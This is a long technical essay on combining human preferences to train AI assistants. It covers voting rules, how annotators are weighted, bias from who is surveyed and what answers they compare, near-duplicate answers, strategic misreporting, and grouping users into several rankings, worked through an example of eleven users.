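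In each of the two tied populations, the method gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so a group that makes up half the population gets its favourite only two-thirds as often as its proportional share. No method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee a group more than 2/M of its proportional share when there are M answers, which is two-thirds for three answers and a fifth for ten.

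In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the films RLHF chose beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, and those Nash learning chose did so in 77%, but α was 0 for both. The new method reached an α of 0.49, but its choices won only 60% of comparisons. With another setting, its win rate rose to 78% and α fell to 0. This trade-off is unavoidable, because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner never picks anyone else's favourite. The effects were smaller in tests on a small language model. When the groups differed in the style they wanted, the new method raised α from 0.38 under direct preference optimisation to 0.50 and lowered the win rate from 84.8% to 84.0%. When they differed in the level of expertise they wanted, α rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

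The condition depends only on users' first choices, so an answer that everyone ranks second gets no credit. It also relies on chance, and a user who needs a warning today gains little from someone else having received one yesterday.

### How much a person has at stake

Some of the eleven users may be asking about a treatment they are about to start, while others are just curious. With equal weights, six curious users could outvote five who will act on the advice. This is a good reason for unequal weights, and Bachmann and colleagues mention it.

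Stakes are hard to measure, and a 20% error in estimating the five's stakes is enough to reverse the Kemeny ranking. People who know that higher stakes bring more weight also have a reason to overstate theirs. A single weight per person also assumes that the ratio between two people's stakes is the same for every pair of options. In the first of the two welfare cases used earlier to illustrate distortion, choosing A over B means that each of the five loses 1.0 and each of the six gains 0.1, so a fair weight for each of the five, relative to each of the six, would be 10. If A is chosen over C, each of the five loses 0.5 and each of the six gains 0.6, so the weight would be 0.83. In the second case, the weight for A and B would be 0.22, although the preference orders are the same as in the first.

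### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Counting all reversed pairs equally assumes that each one is equally bad for every user, so even a method that doesn't estimate stakes makes an assumption about them. Kemeny's axioms determine the distance between two orders, but not how bad a unit of that distance is for each user.

The economist John Harsanyi thought comparing people's utilities was possible and necessary. In 1955 he proved that if the preferences of a group and all its members satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that people can compare utilities by imagining another person's life with that person's tastes, and that an impartial observer with an equal chance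 of being anyone would weight everyone equally. His equal weights therefore apply to utilities on a common scale. They don't justify counting reversed pairs equally, since a reversal can reduce one person's utility far more than another's.

Amartya Sen questioned whether utilities derived from choices between lotteries measure welfare at all, but he thought that comparisons of welfare could be useful without being exact. In one of his examples from 1970, Nero enjoys himself while Rome burns. Most people would say that the Romans' total welfare fell, even though they cannot put a number on Nero's pleasure relative to anyone else's suffering. Sen suggested considering a range of possible weights and accepting the conclusions that hold for all of them.

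Using a range of weights works well for the eleven users. If the designer is confident that w is between 0.8 and 1.1, Kemeny's rule gives A≻B≻C throughout that range. If w could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the range does not settle whether A or B should come first, but it excludes every ranking that puts C above B. Reporting this result is accurate, whereas using a single weight would hide the uncertainty about which option comes first.

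More training data would not necessarily show which answers bring users the most benefit on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn this from pairwise comparisons alone if it has no information about who gave each label. As the proof adds indifferent people to the population, the labels become nearly random, although the few people who care still determine the correct ranking.

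### Expertise

If users are estimating a fact, the case for unequal weights is mathematical. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the most likely ranking is the weighted Kemeny ranking in which someone who judges a pair correctly with probability q has a weight of

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. If the six users are each right 60% of the time, each gets a weight of 0.405. To match them, the five each need 1.2 times that weight, or 0.487, which means being right just under 62% of the time. An advantage of two percentage points in accuracy would reverse the ranking, and a designer would need thousands of questions with known answers to detect it reliably.

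The argument for giving experts more weight does not extend to values. Knowing how often a treatment causes harm doesn't make a doctor an authority on how much risk other people should accept. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about a community's standards, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Expertise justifies extra weight when the evidence concerns facts. Representatives are consulted because of who they are, so giving some of them more weight for being well informed would undermine that purpose.

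Developers also need a way to recognise experts, and most practical methods look for some kind of agreement. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes tracking whether a user tends to prefer the answers of the more capable of two models. It classes users who do as attentive, and users who choose each model about equally often as careless. A user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers could be misclassified. Another method, Crowd-PrefRL, gives less weight to annotators whose choices the model predicts worst. In a group like the eleven, those annotators may simply be the minority. The method also has little effect on a bias that reliable annotators share with everyone else. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested an adapted version on bias towards long answers, and the trained model's answers averaged 386 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 385 under ordinary training.

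### Amount of use and volume of feedback

A provider could instead weight people by how often they use the assistant. Someone who asks a hundred health questions a month encounters the policy a hundred times, so this weighting favours the policy that satisfies users in the most conversations. But how often people use the assistant depends on how well it already serves them. If the five stop asking because they never get warnings, their weight shrinks, and the policy that drove them away looks more popular. People who never use the assistant but are affected by its advice, such as a patient whose carer relies on it, get no weight.

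Standard training has a similar bias even when nobody has chosen any weights. The training loss is a sum over comparisons, so a person who supplies $n_i$ comparisons has $n_i$ times the weight of someone who supplies one. Suppose that each of the five users labels half as many pairs of answers as each of the six, and that the users' labels cover all pairs evenly. This has the same effect as setting w to 0.5 in Borda's rule. A then has 12 points and B has 11, so the direct answer replaces the answer with warnings in first place because the five users labeled fewer pairs.

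Some people can supply far more comparisons than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for an early assistant. If another 80 people had supplied the rest, each of the 20 would have had 16 times as much weight as each of the others. The crowdworkers also rated how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally, so people who often reported weak preferences lost influence as well.

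*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that existing datasets commonly contain more data from some users than from others. Theoretical work, however, often assumes that every user contributes the same amount. For example, one of the error bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove requires every user to label the same number of pairs.

Dividing each person's loss by the number of comparisons they supplied would restore equal weights. It would also add noise, because someone with two careless labels would have as much influence as someone with two thousand careful ones. The correction matters more if prolific annotators have different preferences from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated its results once with every pair counting equally and once with every annotator counting equally, and the two differed by less than one point in each category. A developer can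 easily run the same check before deciding whether to reweight.

### Weights that change during training

Weights can also depend on how well the system already serves each group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested this in federated training, where each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A small language model, Gemma-2B, predicted how people would rank the possible replies. Each country's preference model scored the prediction, and the server combined the scores into one reward.

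In the adaptive version, country g's weight is

$$w_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{j} e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

where $h_g$ is its past score. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the countries' scores are already similar, the server uses a plain average instead.

These are the results for training on a score that gives credit for each reply in its correct place, with more credit for the top places:

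| How the server combined scores | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest score only | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest score only | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Adaptive weights gave the best average and the best fairness index, but the worst-served country did slightly better under a plain average. Srewa and colleagues write that adaptive weights did best for the worst-served group, but the 0.61 they quote matches the average score in their table. Training only on the lowest score did not help the worst-served country either. The gaps in the last column are small, so the choice of weights probably made little difference to that country.

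The fairness index measures only how similar the scores are. Two countries that both score 0.2 get a perfect index of 1, while two that score 0.5 and 0.7 get 0.97, even though the second pair is much better off.

A follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), found a clearer benefit. It added a dataset of opinions among demographic groups in the United States, tested three small models, and had the server use adaptive weights for most of the training. The worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than with plain averaging, and the overall score was usually higher than when the server used only the lowest score. In both studies, the target was a model's prediction of each group's answers, so a high score is only indirect evidence of agreement with people.

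Giving more weight to the groups that are worst served is morally appealing, but it also rewards groups for understating their scores. A group that reports scores 0.1 too low nearly triples its weight relative to the others, and the server cannot check the scores because the group's data are private. The method also gives every country the same starting weight, whatever its population.

### Who may set the weights

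The members of a hiring committee or their employer can agree on weights openly, and everyone knows whom to ask for a change. A public assistant has no such group. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the weights should be chosen democratically, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would have to choose the council's members, and the council would need a rule for its own votes, so the question of weights would come up again. The council would still help, because people can often accept equal votes on a procedure even when they would dispute equal weights on the outcome.

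Coyne would let each user's weight depend on the subject. A company has a legitimate interest in its assistant's tone and may decide that for itself. People with the relevant knowledge should judge whether advice about a dose is correct, and a representative public should decide whether an assistant takes sides in a political controversy. On this view, the health question needs two sets of weights. The weights for its factual part would be based on accuracy, and those for the part that depends on values would be equal or based on stakes. Someone then has to decide how much each part counts in the final reward. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

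Developers can also give some people's preferences zero weight by not hiring them as annotators. Coyne points out that OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, and provisionally rejected those who agreed less than 75% of the time. This was consistent with the researchers' stated aim of aligning the model with their own preferences. The same filter would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public. A company that presented a panel selected this way as independent would be shifting responsibility onto people who never had the power to disagree.

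Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing which answer wins under them, since a designer who knows the profile can choose the winner by choosing w. It would also help to publish the range of weights over which the result holds. For the eleven users under Kemeny's rule, that range ends at 1.2, so the five would know that they would have to justify a weight above 1.2 to change the result.

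## Bias from who is asked, what they compare and how they answer

Choosing weights in advance does not help if the users' answers are unrepresentative, incomplete or false. Bias here means a systematic gap between the combined result and the result the same rule would give with every user's true and complete preferences. A gap is systematic if collecting more answers in the same way does not close it. For the eleven users, Kemeny's rule puts the direct answer (A) first and Borda's rule puts the answer with warnings (B) first, but neither result is biased because both rules use everyone's true order.

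### Who is asked

Suppose that two of the six users who want a direct answer (A) don't reply to a survey. Four respondents then rank A≻B≻C and five rank B≻C≻A. The total Kendall tau distance is 8 for B≻C≻A, 9 for B≻A≻C and 10 for A≻B≻C, so the Kemeny ranking becomes B≻C≻A and the direct answer falls from first place to last. Borda's rule puts B first whether or not the two reply. Its winner would change only if at least three of the five users who rank B first didn't reply.

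When uneven reply rates turn the larger camp into a minority of the replies, a bigger survey is more likely to get the majority wrong. In a large population with the same split, a random sample of 101 people gets the majority between A and B wrong about 18% of the time, and a random sample of 1,001 about 0.2% of the time. But if the larger camp replies two-thirds as often as the smaller one, its share of the replies falls from 55% to 44%, and a survey with 1,001 replies gets the majority wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

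Low turnout is common even in well-run public votes. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that about 6.5% of residents voted in the 2023 round of Paris's participatory budget, and cite evidence that low turnout in such votes benefits wealthier citizens.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of the preference judgements used to train AI come from a very small pool of annotators, some of whom work for the developer. Developers can also ask their own users, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better. This reaches more people, but they choose whether to reply, and *Users as Annotators* points out that they have no incentive to answer consistently.

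Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, to find out how much the choice of people matters. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since the order of the top ten models also varied between random samples of 100 people.

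In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues drew panels from the British and American participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else in the country. Panels from a single group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. In the United States, panels of 100 white people picked models with a higher average rating across the whole population than mixed panels did, but non-white participants were worse off. A designer who checks only the average would miss this harm and prefer the less representative panel.

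PRISM's participants were all English-speaking paid online workers, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), matching participants to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity was feasible only in the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as "roughly representative" by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own. The organisers condensed the results into 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's existing 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic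 tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, and compared the two.

Anthropic's more recent work separates public opinion from the writing of rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges contributions from Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Such reviewers can improve a document, but they are not a sample of the people it affects. Anthropic separately surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record. It weighted the sample to represent the country and included people who don't use AI, whom usage data miss. But the survey covers attitudes to AI, which don't determine how a person would rank three answers to a health question.

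OpenAI's exercise is closer to preference aggregation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rankings with those of an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the replies, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility.

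The 80% could mean that everyone agrees with the rules on most comparisons, or that 70% of people agree with them on every comparison and the other 30% on only a third. Similarly, the eleven users' majority order matches six of them on every pair and the other five on one pair in three. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that requiring people to read English introduced selection bias, and that it did not check the final proposals with participants.

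*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same participants' reasons as well as their rankings. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write and rate their own. The researchers used these ratings to score answers, and tested the scores on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined order on about 75% of pairs, so they represent the group better than its individual members.

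The scoring also favours criteria that the researchers supplied. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote, so each of these had one rater. A supplied criterion with 16 raters therefore scores twice as high as a participant's criterion with the same average rating. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in work of this kind.

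### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each reply by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If four of the six reply, giving each a weight of 1.5 restores the original 6–5 balance. This works if the designer knows that the two who did not reply belong to the same group as the four who did, but in practice designers know people's age or country, not their preferences.

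Suppose that the designer knows only who is older and who is younger:

| | Prefer A≻B≻C | Prefer B≻C≻A |
|---|---|---|
| Older users | 4 | 2 |
| Older users who reply | 2 | 2 |
| Younger users, who all reply | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six older users reply, so each reply gets a weight of 1.5. The weighted totals are 5 for A≻B≻C and 6 for B≻C≻A. The weighted sample has the right balance of ages but the wrong majority, because older people who want direct answers reply less often than older people who want warnings. Reweighting only corrects for differences in reply rates between the categories the designer chose.

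It also makes results noisier. Suppose that a group makes up 30% of users but only 3% of a sample of 1,000. Each of its 30 members then needs a weight of 10, and everyone else a weight of about 0.72. A standard measure of the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

falls from 1,000 to about 285. If nobody from a group replies, as with people who cannot read the survey's language, there is nothing to weight.

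### What people compare

A representative sample of users can still give a biased result if they compare the wrong answers. With all three answers on the list, Borda's rule gives the answer with warnings (B) 16 wins and the direct answer (A) 12. If the developer drops referral (C), A beats B 6–5.

If there are only three fixed answers, people can compare all of them. A real assistant can give an unlimited number of answers, so someone has to choose which ones represent the rest. Developers usually do this by sampling answers from a model, so people rarely compare answers that the model rarely produces.

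Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this leaves out. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India four answers to everyday questions. Three answers covered a range of values, such as from secular to traditional, or from self-expression to economic and physical security. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3. People's choices varied widely in every country, but almost all the English answers from 21 models leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores for both secular values and self-expression. This may overstate the gap between people and models, because the main analysis excludes every case where someone chose the Llama answer.

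When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Training on such sets barely taught models these preferences, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues then asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the shares to 60% and 53% and worked better than sampling from all 21. They used this method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

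Leaving an answer out of the comparison can mislead the developer. In the health example, if annotators never see B, the five users choose C over A, and the developer may conclude that they want referrals when they actually want warnings.

How well a model does also depends on what people talk to it about. In PRISM, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while claude-2 did the opposite.

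### Near-duplicate answers

Sampling also produces many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers cluster around a few ideas and styles, so the number of versions of an answer partly reflects how the developer sampled.

These versions affect Borda's rule by changing how often each answer faces each rival. Let c be the share of opponents that are referrals, and count two versions of the same answer as tied. Against direct answers and answers with warnings, A's average share of wins is 1/22 higher than B's. Against referrals, B's is 10/22 higher. B's overall lead is therefore

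$$\frac{10c-(1-c)}{22}=\frac{11c-1}{22}$$

The answer with warnings (B) comes first if referrals make up more than one-eleventh of the opponents, and the direct answer (A) comes first if they make up less. With one answer of each kind, referrals make up a third, so B comes first. If the model instead writes ten near-identical direct answers, one answer with warnings and one referral, the share of referrals falls to a twelfth and A comes first. A would also come first if the ten copies were of B.

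Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state a condition that rules this out. Let r be the rewards that a training method learns from a list of answers, and r′ the rewards it learns after someone adds an answer x′. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever x′ is within ε of an answer x already on the list,

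$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta$$

for every answer z on the original list. In other words, near-duplicates get nearly equal rewards, and adding one barely changes any other reward. The condition assumes that the vote shares in the data match those in the population.

Standard reward-model training fails this test. Its rewards depend on average shares of wins, and an extra opponent changes those averages however closely it resembles an existing one. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each answer a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible answers that is nearer to it than to any other answer on the list. Training then minimises

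$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

where P(x≻y) is the share of annotators who prefer x, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and the last term keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

For example, suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the list contains the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9,1) changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and gives the new answer 0.395. The two similar answers together have roughly the weight that the third answer had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes training robust to near-duplicates if similar answers have similar value to each annotator.

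Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, standard training gave its highest average reward to descriptions that focused on art instead of romance. The weighted version's rewards hardly changed. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say that it does not show how common the problem is.

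The weights depend on what counts as similar. Suppose a similarity measure places the health answers on a line, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. Referral then gets a weight of 0.25, and B comes first. Another measure might put B at 0.9, because answers with warnings and referrals both mention doctors. Referral's weight is now only 0.05, which is below one-eleventh, so A comes first. Both versions are robust to near-duplicates, yet they produce different winners. As Halpern and colleagues note, developers who use the method don't have to find duplicates, but they still have to decide when two answers are close. That decision should reflect what matters to users, and a measure based on wording may not.

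### Strategic answers

Users may also misreport their preferences to change the result. In the example from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, the six users can make the direct answer (A) win under Borda's rule by falsely reporting A≻C≻B. A then gets 12 points, C gets 11 and B gets 10. A would still win if only five of the six misreported.

Lying can backfire when others do it too. Once the six have reported A≻C≻B, the five can no longer make B win, but they can stop A from winning. If two of the five report C≻B≻A, C wins with 13 points, even though all eleven users prefer B to C.

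No ordinary voting rule is safe from this. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule for choosing a single winner lets some user gain by lying in some profile, provided that:

- users may have any preference order
- at least three options can win
- no single user always decides
- the rule does not use chance

The theorem does not show how often such chances arise, and designers can avoid its result by dropping one of its conditions. For example, if users are choosing only a level of caution, the system can ask each user for their favourite level and choose the median. A user then cannot move the result closer to their true favourite by naming a more extreme level.

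Methods that learn rewards have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves it for two existing methods. One, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off annotator. In the paper's example, the first annotator values answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 0.75, while the second values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks A, because its lowest value is 0.5 and B's is 0.375. If the first annotator pretends that A is worth nothing, A's lowest value falls to 0 and the method picks B, which that annotator prefers. People can therefore gain by seeming worse off than they are, as they can when weights favour the worst-served countries.

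Strategic answers are a bigger worry in a committee than among thousands of annotators, partly because committee members know one another's preferences. Another reason is that a crowdworker who labels a few hundred of many thousands of comparisons has little influence over the model and little reason to lie.

### Order effects, fatigue and missing comparisons

Honest users can also give misleading answers, for example because of the order in which they see the options. Suppose the survey always shows the answer with warnings before the direct answer, and some people choose whichever comes first. If more than one-twelfth of replies (about 8%) are chosen this way, the 6–5 majority for the direct answer becomes a majority for warnings.

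The most recent measurements of how answer order affects verdicts concern AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of annotators. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. Choosing at random would reverse it on 50%. The effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where AI judges ranked five answers at a time. Each position produced the top-ranked answer between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. Neither result shows how large the effect is in people.

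Showing the answers in random order is an easy remedy for order bias. It turns the bias into noise, which pulls every vote share towards 50% but doesn't favour any answer.

The sortition study also found that the longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time. It is less clear what to correct here, because some people may really want more detail. Kirk and colleagues avoided the question by asking the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

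They also did so to reduce fatigue, since their task took 70 minutes on average. Tired people may start to choose at random. A random choice adds half a vote to each side on average, so it has the same effect on the expected margin as not answering. If more than a sixth of the choices that the six made between A and B were random, and the five answered carefully, the expected majority would favour B. This is a danger if people who want short, direct answers are also the least patient with long questionnaires.

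A missing comparison can mislead even when every reply is careful. Bradley–Terry training fills the gap using the other comparisons. If p(A,C) is the predicted share who prefer A to C, then

$$\frac{p(A,B)}{1-p(A,B)}=\frac{p(A,C)}{1-p(A,C)}\cdot\frac{p(C,B)}{1-p(C,B)}$$

Suppose the eleven users never compare A with B directly. They prefer A to C by 6–5, and the model has learned that 99% of people prefer B to C. It then predicts that only about 1% prefer A to B, although 55% actually do. The error arises because the formula assumes that everyone judges the answers on the same scale, while the two groups use different ones.

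*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these predictions are also fragile when a known preference is nearly unanimous. In its example, 2% of people prefer a third option to the second. If 98.01% prefer the first option to the third, the model predicts an even split between the first and the second. If 99.99% do, the formula gives 99.5% for the first. (The paper prints 96%, which seems to be a slip.) An error of one or two percentage points in one comparison can turn a tie into near-unanimity in another, so asking about the missing pair directly is much safer than inferring it.

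### Detecting bias from the data alone

A developer can detect some of these biases without further information, and order effects are the easiest to detect. *DIAL* (2026) adds a bonus b to the score of whichever answer a judge sees first, and shows when the data can separate b from the quality of the answers. If the judge compares only A and B and always sees A first, A could win often because it is better or because of the bonus. Showing the pair in both orders is enough to separate the two effects, as long as the bonus is the same for every pair.

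Other checks need records of who gave each label. With them, a developer can see whether a few people supplied most of the data, or whether someone contradicts their own earlier answers. Many datasets omit these records. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, which at first contained only the average of the annotators' scores and later added the individual ones. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone gave a 3, or that half gave a 1 and half a 5.

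Strategic rankings are much harder to detect, because six people who falsely report A≻C≻B produce the same data as six who mean it. The order is a little suspicious, since it puts the middle level of caution last, but some people do dislike hedged answers most. The data also contain nothing about answers that nobody saw, so a developer has to find those another way, for example by asking people to write the answer they would have wanted.

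The replies also don't show whether anyone failed to respond. Four people with one order and five with another could be a complete group of nine, or a group of eleven with two missing. A designer who knows how many people are missing can at least work out how their answers could change the result. With two missing, the 5–4 vote for B over A could become anything from 6–5 for A to 7–4 for B, so the order of those two is unsettled. B would still beat C whatever the two had said, because all nine people who replied preferred B.

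## Keeping several rankings instead of one

Each of the eleven users holds one of two rankings, A≻B≻C or B≻C≻A. Some users will therefore disagree with any single ranking a rule chooses, and none of them holds the compromise order, B≻A≻C. Keeping both rankings represents every user's preferences exactly.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. An assistant can give different people different answers, whereas an electorate has to share one president. Even when an assistant has to give everyone the same answer, several rankings may describe a divided group better than one.

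### Grouping users by distance

One way to find several rankings is to extend Kemeny's method. A designer picks a number k and looks for the k rankings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ with the smallest

$$\sum_i \min_{j\le k} K(\pi_i,\lambda_j)$$

where $\pi_i$ is user i's order and K is the Kendall tau distance. Each user counts only towards the nearest ranking. With k = 1, this is the ordinary Kemeny ranking. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) describes the task as making the fewest swaps of neighbouring options that leave at most k different orders.

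*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) uses these totals to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. If half the users have one order and half have its reverse, keeping those two rankings brings the total to zero. If every possible order is equally common, the total stays above zero until every order is kept. A single ranking can't distinguish these cases, because the average distance from it is the same in both.

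The choice of k decides which minorities appear. Here are the results for the group of thirteen, which adds two users with the order C≻A≻B:

| Number of rankings | Best rankings | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A≻B≻C | 14 |
| 2 | A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A | 4 |
| 3 | A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A, C≻A≻B | 0 |

With two rankings, neither ranking reflects the preference of the two users who put a referral first. These users are equally far from both rankings, so even which group they join is arbitrary. Adding rankings never increases the total distance from users to their nearest ranking, and that total reaches zero once every distinct order has its own ranking, so a small total is not evidence that k, the number of rankings, is right.

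The choice of distance matters too. Suppose 20 users have the order A≻B≻C, three have A≻C≻B and two have B≻A≻C, and the designer keeps two rankings. By Kendall tau distance, both small groups are one swap from the majority, so the designer keeps A≻B≻C and the larger group's A≻C≻B. Both rankings put A, the direct answer, first. An assistant that gives each user the top answer on the nearest ranking would therefore never give B, the answer with a warning, even to the two users who prefer it.

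Nishimura and Ok's measure counts differences between people's choices across all sets of available options. Swapping the top two answers gives a difference of 4, and swapping the bottom two gives 2. Leaving out the two users therefore gives a total of 8 and leaving out the three gives 6, so the two get the second ranking. This measure is better here because only the two users' disagreement changes which answer comes first.

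A group's ranking can still be a compromise that none of its members holds. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) avoids this by requiring the centre of each group to be an actual person's judgements, a choice intended to be easier for people to accept. According to the paper, there are few results on how to choose the distance measure or the number of groups.

*Beyond Kemeny Medians* offers one way to choose how many rankings to keep. Its algorithm splits users by one comparison at a time, picking the comparison that leaves the least disagreement within the resulting groups. For the thirteen users, the best first split is A against C, narrowly ahead of A against B. This split puts the two who want a referral with the five who want warnings, and a second split separates them. The algorithm gives a Kemeny ranking for each final group, along with the group's share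 of the population. A penalty for each extra group stops the splitting. In tests on artificial data with eight tight groups, the remaining disagreement levelled off at eight groups, but real users are seldom divided so clearly.

### Groups of annotators who disagree about sexism

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) had to choose k, the number of groups, for real people in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*. They grouped annotators who had labelled tweets as sexist or not, using how often each person said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided their labels between yes and no.

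For the 390 Spanish annotators, two groups (k = 2) did best on a standard score of how compact and separate the groups are. But one group contained both people who labelled 7% of tweets as sexist and people who labelled 89%. They look alike on the third measure because each person gives the same label almost every time. Mohammadi and colleagues instead chose three groups (k = 3), whose members labelled an average of 27%, 47% and 68% of tweets as sexist. They were right to overrule the score, since using two groups put together people they wanted to tell apart.

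Among the 348 English annotators, membership in these groups was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, so a developer who sorted people by those categories would have missed the division.

Mohammadi and colleagues then trained a model for each group. When they refined the English models only on tweets where the groups disagreed, the models' answers were more extreme than the groups' own. One group answered yes for 22% of tweets, but its model output yes for 1.5%. The other group answered yes for 64%, and its model output yes for 95%. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed fixed this. The same risk applies to any system of this kind. For example, a health assistant trained for the five users only on questions where they differ from the six might add warnings to everything.

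### Letting people say how far they will move

All these methods assign people to groups without checking whether they accept the result. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) propose that each person supply a value system and a limit on how far they will move from it. They aim to form groups that each have a value system all members can accept, instead of the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues compute.

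The method works as follows:

1. It links people whose value systems are close enough to satisfy both people's limits.
2. In each round, everyone moves towards the people they are linked to, while a gradually weakening force pulls them back towards their own views.
3. Links break between people who are too far apart, and new links form between people who have come close enough.
4. People who remain connected, directly or through others, end up with the same value system.

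No central computer has to hold everyone's data, because people exchange their current numbers only with those they are linked to.

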